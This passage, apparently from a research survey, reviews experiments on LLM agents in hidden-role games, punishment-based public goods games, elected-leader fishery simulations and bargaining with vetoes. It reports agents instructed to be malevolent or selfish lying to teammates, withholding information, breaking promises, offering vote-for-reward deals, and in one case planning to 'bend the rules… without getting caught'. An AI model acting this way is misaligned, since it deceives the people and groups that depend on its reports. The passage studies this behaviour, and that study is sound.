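If the town has a single detective, who privately learns one player's allegiance each round, the mafia must make up a fixed fraction of the town to have a reasonable chance of winning. In a large enough town, the citizens can win with a probability that doesn't shrink as the town grows, even if nearly one player in 49 belongs to the mafia. Without the detective, a mafia that large would be practically certain to win.

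The detective's winning strategy is to collect the names of confirmed citizens, secretly send the list to everyone on it, and then ask to be eliminated. The detective's death reveals its role and so proves that the list is genuine. The confirmed citizens can then coordinate their votes, as the mafia coordinates its killings. To discourage impostors, the town eliminates everyone who claims to be the detective. Exposing mafiosi would not be enough to win, because the detective will live long enough to find about half of them at most, and the other half would still beat the town.

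This strategy depends on the rule that an eliminated player's identity becomes public. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, tested what LLM agents do with inside knowledge that they can't prove. In their four-player version, the mafioso kills one villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote. The mafioso and the detective normally accuse each other, so the remaining villager decides. Costa and Vicente fit the mafia's chance of winning, p, with the formula

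log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d),

where m measures how well the mafioso deceives, d how well the detective gets its information across, and v how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If v is zero, the villager votes at random and the detective's knowledge is worth nothing, however clearly it speaks. This is the babbling case again, except that here the cause lies in the listener's ability rather than in anyone's incentives.

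Across 14,000 games with ten models from 2025 or earlier, models varied greatly in how readily they shared information as the detective and how often they voted correctly as the villager. GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of its games as detective, while Llama 3.1 8B never disclosed its role in 69.9%. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, no better than chance. Detectives also did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last. An aligned agent's private information can thus be wasted because the agent doesn't share it or because the group doesn't believe it. Either failure lowers the group's result in the same way as a misaligned agent that withholds what it knows.

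### One misaligned player in Werewolf

Fauchard and colleagues come closest to measuring how much more harm a misaligned agent does when its role gives it information or a special ability. In their eight-player version of Werewolf, two Werewolves play against a village team of four ordinary Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night the Seer learns one player's role, the Doctor protects one player, and a Werewolf picks a victim. By day the survivors debate for up to eight speaking turns, bidding for each turn, and then vote secretly, with a strict majority needed to eliminate a player. The village wins by eliminating both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win when they equal the village in number.

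A dead player's role is never revealed, so the Seer can't prove its honesty by dying, as Braverman's detective could, and everything it says is cheap talk. The other players also don't know that a misaligned Seer is biased, so they can't correct for the bias as the listener can with Sobel and Crawford's budget agent.

Players are benevolent by default, meaning that their goal is for their own team to win. In each game, at most one player has a different goal. An individualistic player's only goal is to stay alive, and a malevolent player's goal is for the other team to win. Fauchard and colleagues ran 30 games for every combination of role, objective and model, using Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B, all much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

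When everyone was benevolent, the village won 70.75% of games on average. A village without a Seer or a Doctor that eliminated a random player every day would win 8 games in 35, or about 23%. The two special roles and the discussion together therefore raise the win rate by almost 50 percentage points, a large gain that a misaligned player could undo.

One individualistic player on the village side lowered the win rate by 13.75 points on average and by up to 37. A malevolent player lowered it more, by as much as 57 points when that player was the Seer. For example, when an ordinary Villager ran on Qwen, the village won 70% of games if that Villager was benevolent, 73% if individualistic and 33% if malevolent. When the Doctor ran on Llama, the village won 67%, 40% and 30% respectively.

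The table gives the p-value for each misaligned village role against the benevolent baseline.

| Role and objective | Gemma | GPT-5 mini | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager, individualistic | 0.115 | 0.412 | 0.771 | 1.000 |
| Seer, individualistic | 0.196 | 0.771 | 0.532 | 0.295 |
| Doctor, individualistic | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.008 |
| Villager, malevolent | 0.0002 | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
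| Seer, malevolent | 0.021 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | <0.0001 |
| Doctor, malevolent | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

With 30 games on each side and a baseline near 70%, a p-value of 0.069 corresponds to a drop of about 27 percentage points, 0.009 to about 37, and 0.0002 to about 50.

### A selfish Doctor and a lying Seer

Individualistic Doctors, which care only about their own survival, protected themselves more often than benevolent Doctors did, leaving the Seer unprotected on those nights. The share of nights on which Doctors protected themselves rose from 5.7% to 38% with Qwen and from 15% to 70% with Gemma. The increases were smaller for GPT-5 mini (9% to 24%) and Llama (14% to 33%).

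Self-protection can't be the whole explanation. Gemma's Doctors protected themselves about three times as often as GPT-5 mini's, yet the identical p-values suggest that the village lost about the same number of games with both models. The selfish Doctors also spoke less openly. Across all models, the share of their statements that revealed their role or named the player they had protected fell from 44% to 34%. Fauchard and colleagues counted typical phrases to get these shares, and treat them as evidence that openness fell rather than as exact rates. Individualistic players on the village side did not survive significantly more often.

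The Seer can do harm by withholding what it knows or by making things up. Individualistic Seers mostly withheld information, and the share of their statements that revealed their role or a result fell from 53% to 37%. In one game, a Seer that had identified a Werewolf reasoned that revealing this would "paint a target on my back", and planned to stay neutral and let the village find the culprit. Malevolent Seers still revealed their role or a result in 45% of their statements, but used their credibility to mislead. One planned to earn trust with a safe claim, that it had checked a player the Werewolves had just killed and found them innocent, and then to cast suspicion on the Doctor. Another pressed for a vote against an innocent player while promising to check someone else that night. These examples come from the handful of reasoning traces most typical of each objective, so they illustrate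 the strategies but can't be used to estimate how common each one was.

A Seer who lies hurts the village more than one who says nothing. Silence leaves the village roughly where it would be without a Seer, but a lie that gets an innocent player eliminated uses up the daily vote and removes a member of the village. Under random voting, a village wins 47% of the time after eliminating a Werewolf on the first day and 13% after eliminating an innocent player. With Qwen, the 57-point drop leaves the village at about 10%, below the 23% it would get from voting at random with no Seer and no Doctor, so it would do better to ignore its Seer.

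A malevolent Seer therefore harms the village in two ways: the village loses an honest Seer's help, and it gains a saboteur it trusts. A malevolent Villager deprives the village of very little help, because three other Villagers do the same job. Games with a Seer that never speaks would separate the two harms, but the experiment didn't include any.

### Does power amplify the harm?

Fauchard and colleagues conclude that the power of a role amplifies the damage from misalignment. Their significance tests don't directly test this, because each compares a misaligned player with the benevolent baseline in the same role, not one role with another. Even if the effect were significant for the Seer and insignificant for the Villager, that would not show that the two effects differ. All twelve malevolent combinations on the village side are significant, including the four with ordinary Villagers.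 Of the twelve individualistic combinations, only the Qwen Doctor is significant.

The many insignificant results are weak evidence of harmlessness, because the experiment is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% level, each side of the comparison needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

games. Starting from 70.75%, 30 games per side are enough for a drop of about 34 points. (Fisher's exact test, which the study used, is a little stricter, so the true threshold is somewhat higher.) The average individualistic drop of 13.75 points would need about 190 games per side. With 30, the chance of detecting it in any one combination was only about one in five.

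Combining the four models gives a better answer. If the Doctor's p-values mean what they appear to, individualistic Doctors lowered the village's results by 27 points with each of three models and by 37 with Qwen, or about 29 on average. Since the average drop across all roles was 13.75 points, individualistic Villagers and Seers would have lowered results by only about 6 points on average. The 23-point gap between Doctors and the other two roles is roughly three times its standard error. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, but it suggests that the Doctor's ability makes selfishness more harmful and that a selfish Seer does surprisingly little damage.

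For malevolent players, the same conversion gives an average drop of about 45 points for the Seer and 38 each for the Doctor and the ordinary Villager. The Seer's extra 7 points are barely more than their standard error of about 6, and reliably detecting a difference that small would take some 650 games per role. The results also varied by model. The Seer did about 20 points more harm than the Villager with Qwen and GPT-5 mini, nearly the same harm with Llama, and less with Gemma. Even for Qwen, the most extreme case, a direct test of the Seer's roughly 3 wins in 30 against the Villager's 10 gives p = 0.06. It is plausible that private information amplifies sabotage, and the theory of the game supports this, but these data don't establish it.

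The drops overstate the harm to expect in an ordinary game, because the Werewolves could not kill the player under study on the first night. If they picked that player, the program made them choose again. The misaligned player therefore always got to act, whereas in an ordinary game some misaligned Seers would die before they could speak.

The same benevolent games could serve as the baseline for several roles. Fauchard and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias comparisons between roles, and a shared baseline does help there, because its random error largely cancels out. But if the village did well by chance in a model's benevolent games, every role on that model looks more harmful than it is. Fauchard and colleagues also excluded benevolent games in which the first victim had a special role. If they applied this rule to the Villager's baseline too, the Villager's harm is probably overstated,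 because the Seer or the Doctor could still die on the first night in the games with a misaligned Villager. The true gap between the special roles and the Villager would then be wider than it appears.

The results for the Werewolves are a check on the method. A Werewolf that cares only about its own survival still needs its team to win, so its new objective hardly conflicts with the old one. Yet the village won significantly less often after this change with Gemma (p = 0.037) and Qwen (p = 0.009), apparently because an instruction to survive made these Werewolves play better. Malevolent Werewolves, which wanted their own team to lose, made a significant difference only with GPT-5 mini. A new objective therefore changes how well an agent plays as well as what it plays for, and some of the harm on the village side may also be due to the wording of the instructions.

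An earlier workshop version of the study, *Objective Misalignment in LLM-based Multi Agent Social Deception Game*, drew a stronger conclusion. According to its abstract, misaligned agents "often succeed in achieving their own objectives", and power differences amplify the effects. The later paper repeats the claim about power but reports no significant survival benefit for selfish players in the village.

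Other experiments with hidden roles usually keep the objectives set by the rules. Costa and Vicente varied which model played each role but kept each role's objective the same. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark built on Werewolf, measures how well LLMs lie and catch liars. Neither includes a dishonest detective, so the Werewolf study's estimates of harm by role have not yet been independently replicated.

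## Authority to reward and punish

Suppose the company lets one purchasing agent cut or raise the other departments' allocations for the next quarter. Even if this agent has the same spending limits as the others and no extra information, it has power over them because it can cut the allocation of a department that overspends. Experiments on people have mostly given this power to every member of a group at once, and they show why the threat of punishment works.

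### How punishment sustains contributions

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999, journal version 2000), Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token put into the common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. In one version the round ended there, and in the other the students then saw what each member had given and could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%, and the punisher paid 1 token for one point, 4 for three points and 30 for ten.

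If everyone cares only about money, allowing punishment should change nothing. In the last round a punisher pays and gets nothing back, so nobody punishes, and nobody has a reason to contribute. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. But when the students' groups stayed together, average contributions were 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. In the last round, 53% gave nothing without punishment, and 82.5% gave everything with it. Punishment also raised contributions when the groups changed at random every round and nobody could tell whom they had met before (11.5 tokens with it, 3.7 without).

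Carrying out the threat costs little if several people share it. When three members give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the free-rider earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 he would earn by also giving everything. Three punishment points cut the 44 to 30.8, so free-riding no longer pays, and if each contributor assigns one point, each spends only 1 token. In the stable groups, students who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, well over the three needed.

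Fehr and Gächter explain the result by arguing that some people are selfish, while others contribute if the rest do and will pay to punish those who don't. Without punishment, an angry contributor can respond only by giving less, which hurts the other contributors too. The peasants in Borah's king game had the same problem. Punishment lets a contributor penalize only the free-rider and keep giving.

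LLM groups may need this remedy less often, because their contributions don't always fall over time. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested a version of the same game with Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Human contributions fell from round to round, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size.

### When only one agent may punish

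Punishing is itself a contribution to the public good, since the punisher gives something up and everyone benefits. *When Punishment Pays* describes how members who contribute but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish, so punishment may die out, and cooperation with it. People who have been punished may also retaliate.

Giving only one agent the right to punish removes both problems, since that agent can't leave the job to others and nobody can punish it back. But the group then depends on that agent being willing to punish and choosing the right targets. In the experiment in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), groups in which everyone could punish failed to overcome free-riding. Groups sustained cooperation when members could hand their punishment power to others, because cooperators who didn't want to punish gave theirs to people who did.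 *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) found that groups left the punishing to their strongest member without any agreement, even when that member lost money by it.

However, a single punisher doesn't always raise contributions. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, compared a single punisher with peer punishment when players saw one another's contributions with varying accuracy. Peers often punished people who had cooperated and the central punisher did not, but cooperation was no higher under the central punisher. Punishment can also sustain a harmful norm, as *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports from a game where contributing was inefficient.

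### The Hierarchical Game

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave the right to punish to one LLM agent in a group of five. In their Hierarchical Game, each agent receives 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds and decides privately how much to contribute. The program multiplies the total by 1.6 and splits it equally, so each token given returns 0.32 to the giver. The workers see only the total, but the manager sees every contribution. It can spend up to 10 tokens a round on fines and up to 10 on rewards, and each token spent takes 3 from the target or adds 3. (Seyedin and colleagues credit this rate to Fehr and Gächter, whose fines were in fact percentages at a rising price.)

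In the standard version, the group elects its manager every five rounds. The incumbent defends its record, the candidates make speeches and may send private offers to voters, and whoever gets the most votes wins. Before each contribution, an agent can send one public message and one private message. The prompt gives every agent, including the manager, the individualistic objective of maximising its own total earnings.

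The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, all much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

### What a fine has to cost

A worker that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens keeps the 20 but loses 6.4 from its share of the pool, for a net gain of 13.6. A fine that costs the manager 4 takes 12 from the worker, which is less than that gain. A fine that costs 5 takes 15, so a worker that expects it does better to contribute. The manager's budget of 10 covers two such fines.

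The manager pays for fines out of its own earnings. If spending 5 tokens on a fine brings one worker back to full contribution in the next round, the manager gets 6.4 back from its share of the pool, a profit of 1.4. It gains another 6.4 in every further round in which the worker would otherwise have given nothing. A selfish manager therefore has a reason to punish until near the end, but not in the last round. If everyone knows which round is last, the theoretical argument against punishment among selfish students also applies here. For the group as a whole, a fine destroys 20 tokens (5 of the manager's and 15 of the worker's) and a worker's full contribution adds 12 per round, so the group comes out ahead after two rounds.

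A reward of 5 tokens would also outweigh the temptation, since it adds 15 to the worker's earnings. But the manager has to pay rewards every round, and its budget covers only two of the four workers. It spends nothing on a threat if everyone believes it.

The threat can fail if many workers free-ride at once. The manager's fines can take at most 30 tokens a round in total. That is enough to deter two free-riders, at 15 tokens each, but not three, at 10 each. A worker that expects two others to give nothing can therefore safely join them. A manager could prevent this by announcing the order in which it will fine free-riders. The first two workers on the list would then always contribute, and a third that gave nothing would face the full fine.

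### How much of the effect comes from the manager?

Grok's cooperation rate was 16% in groups that had no manager and could not communicate, and 100% in groups that had a manager and could communicate. The paper's abstract describes this as the change once a manager could punish Grok, but the table shows the effects of a manager and of communication separately. In each pair of figures, the percentage is the share of turns in which an agent cooperated, and the number after it is the average contribution out of 20. The last column gives the gain in tokens per agent when a group had a permanent manager. All agents in a group ran on the same model.

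| Model | No talk, no manager | The same, second experiment | Talk, no manager | Gain with a permanent manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 19.9 | 340 |
| Grok 3 | 16%, 1.5 | 4.5%, 0.4 | 95%, 19.0 | 330 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96%, 12.0 | 55.5%, 5.6 | 93%, 18.5 | 323 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64%, 8.4 | 97%, 9.7 | 100%, 15.1 | 310 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7%, 9.95 | 99.5%, 9.95 | 100%, 10.0 | 279 |
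| Qwen Plus | 0%, 0.0 | 0%, 0.0 | 62%, 5.7 | 227 |

Grok cooperated in 95% of turns with talk alone, so the manager can account for only the last five points. Qwen cooperated in 62% of turns with talk alone and in 56% to 76% with a manager, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating. But in a separate experiment, which added a line to the prompt about whether the other players were people or AI systems, all-Qwen groups with an elected manager cooperated in 88.5% to 96.5% of turns. The evidence on whether a manager adds to the effect of talk for Qwen therefore conflicts. The two experiments without talk or a manager used the same conditions, yet Gemini's cooperation rate differed by 40 points between them and DeepSeek's by 33.

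The percentages can also overstate cooperation, because any contribution above zero counts as cooperation. A Claude group without communication is rated 100% cooperative although its members give half of what they have and each earns 26 tokens a round instead of a possible 32.

Mixed groups provide better evidence that a manager helps, because their agents could talk with or without one. Seyedin and colleagues formed six groups, each with five of the six models. With an elected manager, all six groups cooperated in 99% to 100% of turns. Without one, the group that lacked Qwen still cooperated in 99.5% of turns, but the five groups with Qwen cooperated in only 80.5% to 90%. In the unmanaged groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell towards zero by round 20.

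Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector but not two. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager. But the mixed group without Grok also had one defector by their classification, and it fell to 85.5%. The makeup of the rest of the group seems to matter as much as the number of defectors. This is tentative because each unmanaged group was run only twice.

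In another experiment, a permanent manager running on one model supervised four workers running on another, again with two runs per pairing. Qwen workers cooperated in 91% to 95% of turns under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, but some all-Qwen groups with an elected manager did at least as well. Claude workers under a Qwen manager cooperated in every turn but gave only 10.0 tokens on average. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a weak manager cannot stop good workers from cooperating. However, Claude groups that could talk and had no manager gave 19.9 tokens, so the Qwen manager may have cut contributions by about half.

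It is unclear whether the fines had any effect. The results for these pairings list no fines or rewards. Some Qwen workers free-rode and went unpunished, so the lack of fines does not mean that the threat of them deterred everyone. Testing a manager with the title but no budgets would show whether the threat matters. The paper lists the manager's powers among the things to vary, but none of its twelve experiments varies them.

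### Broken promises and hidden fines

Qwen's agents sometimes promised more tokens than they gave. Across all experiments, they made 143 explicit promises of a number of tokens and broke 13.3% of them, about 19. With a manager, between 13% and 33% of their messages containing a promise didn't match what they gave. The figure was 20% when they could talk but had no manager, so having a manager apparently didn't make them more honest.

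The deception measure is less reliable because it also covers vague promises. A classifier turns a general statement of support for cooperation into a promise of about 17.5 tokens, and a gap of more than 5 tokens between the promise and the amount given counts as deception. An agent that praises cooperation and then gives 10 tokens is therefore classed as deceptive.

For three other models, broken promises became slightly more common when the manager's decisions were less visible. When everyone could see each fine and the reason for it, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok had a deception rate of zero. When the target saw only that it had lost tokens, without a reason or a name, the rates were 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3%. Qwen stayed at about 21% either way. Seyedin and colleagues compare the increase in the three models to the way people behave better when they feel watched. But the manager saw every contribution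 in all versions, so the workers were equally likely to be caught however much they learned about the manager's conduct.

The missing explanation may matter more than the watching. *Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) found that among people, punishment combined with a statement of the norm produced higher and more stable cooperation than either did alone, at a lower cost to the group. The LLM differences are too small to settle this. Each condition had five runs of five agents over 20 rounds, so 2.4% is at most a dozen messages, and Seyedin and colleagues advise caution about gaps of a few points.

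### When the post is paid

A salary of 5 tokens a round makes a five-round term worth 25 tokens, not counting what the manager spends on fines and rewards. More models offered private deals when the manager received this salary. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made no such offers without it, but made 7.2, 4.2 and 1.4 per 100 agent-turns with it. Claude and Qwen already made offers without the salary. With it, Claude's rate rose only from 20.0 to 23.8, while Qwen's more than doubled, from 12.0 to 26.0. GPT-4o made no offers with or without it. Deal-making declined when the post cost its holder 3 tokens a round.

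Not all of this is clearly corruption. Seyedin and colleagues define a deal offer as a trade of votes for rewards, and one of Claude's messages asks for a vote and promises to reward cooperators. But the Qwen, Gemini and GPT-4o messages printed as examples propose only that both agents contribute more, which is what the group needs. The researchers have not checked the categories against human judgment. The agents also rarely kept their deals. Of those the researchers could follow to the end, 18% went through, the voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%.

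### Elections that change nothing

Groups of a single model held 27 elections and never replaced their manager. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48 elections, and each time the role passed between Claude and Grok. Votes were spread over several candidates, which makes an incumbent very hard to remove when there are only five voters. An incumbent that votes for itself needs just one more vote to win if the other three go to different challengers.

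Seyedin and colleagues conclude that elections fail to correct bad leadership, but their groups had little bad leadership to correct. The mixed groups with elected managers cooperated in nearly every turn, so keeping the manager was reasonable. A Qwen group would have benefited from a better manager, but every challenger was another copy of Qwen. To test whether voters can remove a harmful manager, an experimenter would have to install one and offer a better candidate.

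Elections can also make sanctions more effective by giving them legitimacy. The human studies reviewed in *Punishment* suggest that punishment promotes cooperation better when the group decides on it by consensus. Seyedin and colleagues, however, found permanent managers more effective than elected or rotating ones. They ran each version five times per model and reported no variance, so this ranking may not replicate.

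### Good contributors as managers

Claude and Grok ranked as the best managers, although Grok gave almost nothing when it had no manager and could not talk. GPT-4o, which cooperated in over 99% of its turns, ranked fifth as a manager. Seyedin and colleagues infer that a model that is a good team member isn't necessarily a good manager.

Most of this contrast probably comes from the measure. GPT-4o contributes in nearly every turn, but only about 10 tokens. The workers in these groups run on the same model as their manager, so a GPT-4o manager has workers who give 10 tokens and a Grok manager has workers who give 19 once they can talk. The six models rank in the same order as permanent managers as they do by how much they give when they can talk but have no manager. The ranking of managers could therefore arise even if all six managed equally well.

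Rewards distort the ranking further. Each token that a manager spends on rewards adds 3 to a worker's earnings, so a generous manager raises the group's total without any change in contributions. Over 20 rounds, rewards can add as much as 80 tokens per agent, more than the gap of 61 between Claude and GPT-4o. The earnings also seem to contain an error. If they are gains over the 20 tokens a round, the most an agent could average is 320 (240 from full contribution by everyone and 80 from rewards), but the figure for Claude is 340.

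Pairing managers with workers of a different model gives a fairer comparison. With Qwen workers, contributions averaged 19.0 tokens under Grok, 18.4 under Claude and 13.4 under GPT-4o. GPT-4o may well be a mediocre manager, but the evidence is only two runs.

### Leaders who can only propose

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, studied leaders with no budget for fines or rewards. They extended the GovSim fishery to groups of eight or twenty agents, six monthly cycles, and a stock that grows by a random factor between 1 and 3 each month. Each cycle, four candidates write agendas and the other agents elect one of them. The winner's agenda goes into every agent's prompt. Each agent then chooses a catch of up to 100 tons. The leader alone then sees what each agent caught, writes a report and opens the discussion.

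The leader may promise penalties in its agenda, but nothing in the simulation carries them out. Its only advantages are that it speaks first, sets the agenda and sees the private figures, which it may misreport.

Each candidate has one of four attitudes. Altruistic candidates put the others first, prosocial ones want everyone to do well, individualistic ones care only about their own catch, and competitive ones also want the others to do worse. The voters are neutral. Some groups had no leader, and others had a permanent leader with one of these attitudes. Depending on the prompt, the agents were either asked to be honest or allowed to conceal and manipulate information. Each cell gives the group's total catch in tons, followed by the number of cycles it survived out of six. A catch of 100 usually means that the group emptied the lake in the first month.

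| Model and prompt | No leader | Elected leader | Permanent prosocial leader | Permanent competitive leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, honest | 118, 1.9 | 179, 4.5 | 221, 5.8 | 101, 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, deceptive | 118, 1.9 | 168, 4.1 | 197, 5.2 | 100, 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, honest | 153, 3.5 | 178, 5.4 | 173, 6.0 | 100, 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, deceptive | 127, 3.4 | 133, 3.3 | 166, 5.0 | 100, 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, honest | 114, 5.9 | 213, 5.7 | 224, 6.0 | 100, 1.0 |
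| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deceptive | 129, 5.2 | 206, 5.8 | 211, 6.0 | 100, 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1, honest, 20 agents | 100, 1.0 | 161, 5.6 | 173, 6.0 | 105, 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1, deceptive, 20 agents | 100, 1.0 | 134, 3.1 | 135, 4.0 | 100, 1.0 |

Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised welfare (the total catch) by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with no leader. A simple average over the eight rows gives smaller gains, about 43% and 58%. The benefit also depends on the model. GPT-4o's groups lasted more than twice as long with an elected leader, while GPT-4.1's groups of eight gained almost nothing under the deceptive prompt. Gemini's groups already survived without a leader, but having one got the agents to fish more. They caught about 4.7 tons per agent a month with a leader and an honest prompt, compared with only about 2.4 without a leader.

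Leaders most likely help because they give everyone the same number to follow. At the average growth rate, eight agents can take 6.25 tons each from a full lake, and it will be full again the next month. Several agendas in the paper propose 5 tons each, and in one run the agents still remembered and endorsed that quota in the sixth month. A stated limit also helped the agents in the original GovSim. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) found that a simple message appealing to goodwill could sustain high contributions among people over many rounds without punishment.

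Groups with elected leaders also differ from leaderless groups in their members. Their four candidates usually include an altruist, which takes very little fish whether or not it wins. But this difference can't explain why groups with a permanent prosocial leader survive, since only one of their members has a special attitude. With GPT-4o and an honest prompt, 90% of these groups survived, compared with none of the leaderless groups. One agent's restraint couldn't save a lake that the other seven were emptying. Giving a leaderless group a ready-made quota in its prompt would show whether the leader matters or only the text of the quota.

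Elections protected these groups from bad leaders, but in every row a permanent prosocial leader sustained the lake longer than elected leaders did. The voters also had an easy choice, because selfish candidates tended to state their intentions in their agendas. Prosocial and altruistic candidates usually won, and competitive ones often got no votes. One individualist, whose prompt allowed it to deceive, included this step in its plan: "Look for opportunities to bend the rules in my favor without getting caught." Elections may protect a group much less from a candidate that hides its objective.

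### A right to sanction and a right to take

A king in Borah's game can take the whole remaining pool, while managers and elected leaders mostly helped their groups or made little difference. This contrast may come from the rules. A king gains from what it takes, but a manager loses a token for every three it destroys and recovers the loss only if the others contribute more. So even a selfish manager profits from its power only by getting the group to cooperate. It may contribute nothing itself, since nobody can fine it, but the group then loses only 12 of a possible 160 tokens a round.

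The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. SovSim's agents could not talk to each other, and talk accounts for much of the cooperation in the Hierarchical Game. The games, the prompts and most of the models also differ. GPT-4o took part in all three experiments, but it is a poor test case because its kings also preserved the pool. A proper test would use the same model and resource throughout and vary only whether one agent has a larger allowance, a budget for fines, or just the right to propose a quota.

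The permanent competitive leaders are a warning against treating coordination as harmless. They emptied the lake almost at once by using an unlimited right to fish that every agent had. With Gemini and an honest prompt, the leader took 64.5 tons a cycle, while the other seven agents took about 5 each, which the lake could have sustained. In groups that elected their leader from all four types, the competitive candidate seldom won and took only about 9 tons a cycle. Seeing another agent's quota in the prompt apparently restrained it, though the groups differ in other ways too.

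The argument from self-interest also doesn't hold if the manager wants the group to fail. Suppose such a manager contributes nothing and spends its whole budget on fining contributors. Even if the workers keep contributing everything, the group earns 108 tokens a round instead of 160, barely more than the 100 it would earn with no contributions and no fines. If the workers stop contributing, it earns 60. The Hierarchical Game has no manager with a malevolent objective, so this example shows only what the rules permit.

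An agent with the right to punish can also use it to enrich itself if it profits from each fine. If a manager could keep the fines, it would make 20 tokens a round from its budget regardless of whom it fined. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) tested a mild form of this on people. One person could keep $20 or share it equally with another, and a third could then take $5 or $10 from the first. When the third person earned a bonus for punishing, fewer people shared than when there was no punisher.

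In a repeated version, paid punishers penalised selfish choices more often than unpaid punishers did (72% against 51%), but they also penalised fair choices more often (23% against 8%). People started sharing less before a paid punisher had done anything to them. Sharing recovered when the rules let punishers penalise only those who had kept everything. An equivalent rule for a purchasing manager would let it cut an allocation only after a recorded overspend, and would never let the money it cuts go to its own department.

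## Vetoes and unequal bargaining positions

A company may also let one purchasing agent block large orders. This agent can only refuse, unlike one that draws last on a shared budget and can take what it likes. Two simple games show how much the right to refuse is worth by itself.

### Dividing money with and without a veto

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money between itself and another player, and the division is final. In the ultimatum game, the other player, called the responder, can refuse the division, and then both get nothing. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe the standard prediction that players who care only about money will keep everything as dictators and accept any offer above zero as responders. The right to refuse should therefore gain the responder almost nothing.

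People offer considerably more when the recipient can veto the split. In the dictator game, which has no veto, they give away about 28% on average, according to a meta-study cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025). Human proposers in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer, commonly offer 40% to 50%.

Einwiller and colleagues put eight small or older models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, in the dictator's role. They varied the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts) and worded the task in ten neutral ways. Most models usually split the money equally, whatever the prompt. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect. The longer prompts that companies use for their own chatbots sometimes had a large one. DeepSeek's prompt made four of the models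 markedly more generous and Grok's made three more generous, while Claude's had little effect. Trivial details also mattered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the currency was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin".

An equal split is weak evidence that the model is generous, since it has no use for the $10 and represents nobody who wants it. A purchasing agent dividing a budget between its own department and another would be representing a party that wants the money.

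*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports that LLM agents with human profiles offered an average of 41 out of 100 in a single-round ultimatum game. When 300 pairs played ten rounds, the average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9. Refusals peaked at 19% in round seven, then dropped to about 2%. By the end, responders were accepting roughly the amount that humans give in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

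LLM responders with a veto got less (41%) than LLM recipients without one (about 50%), but the models and prompts differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of the veto's effect. Running the same model with the same prompt in both games would show that effect.

A veto also loses its force if everyone knows its holder won't use it. According to the literature review in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), LLMs reject low offers, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers. Telling an agent to maximise its payoff may therefore weaken it in a one-off deal, because a proposer who knows the instruction can offer next to nothing. People may reject offers from agents more readily than offers from other people. In surveys of 2,658 people in the UK and the US, Niszczota and Antoniou found that respondents thought it more appropriate to reject an offer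 from a machine than one from a human.

### Two vetoes among six parties

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023; published at NeurIPS 2024) tested vetoes in a larger group. Its best model was GPT-4, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In one version of the game, a company wants to build a coastal sports complex and needs a grant from a ministry. The other four parties are an environmental group, a trade union, the city's governor and the neighbouring cities. The six parties negotiate over five issues, such as the size of the grant and the location, with 720 possible deals.

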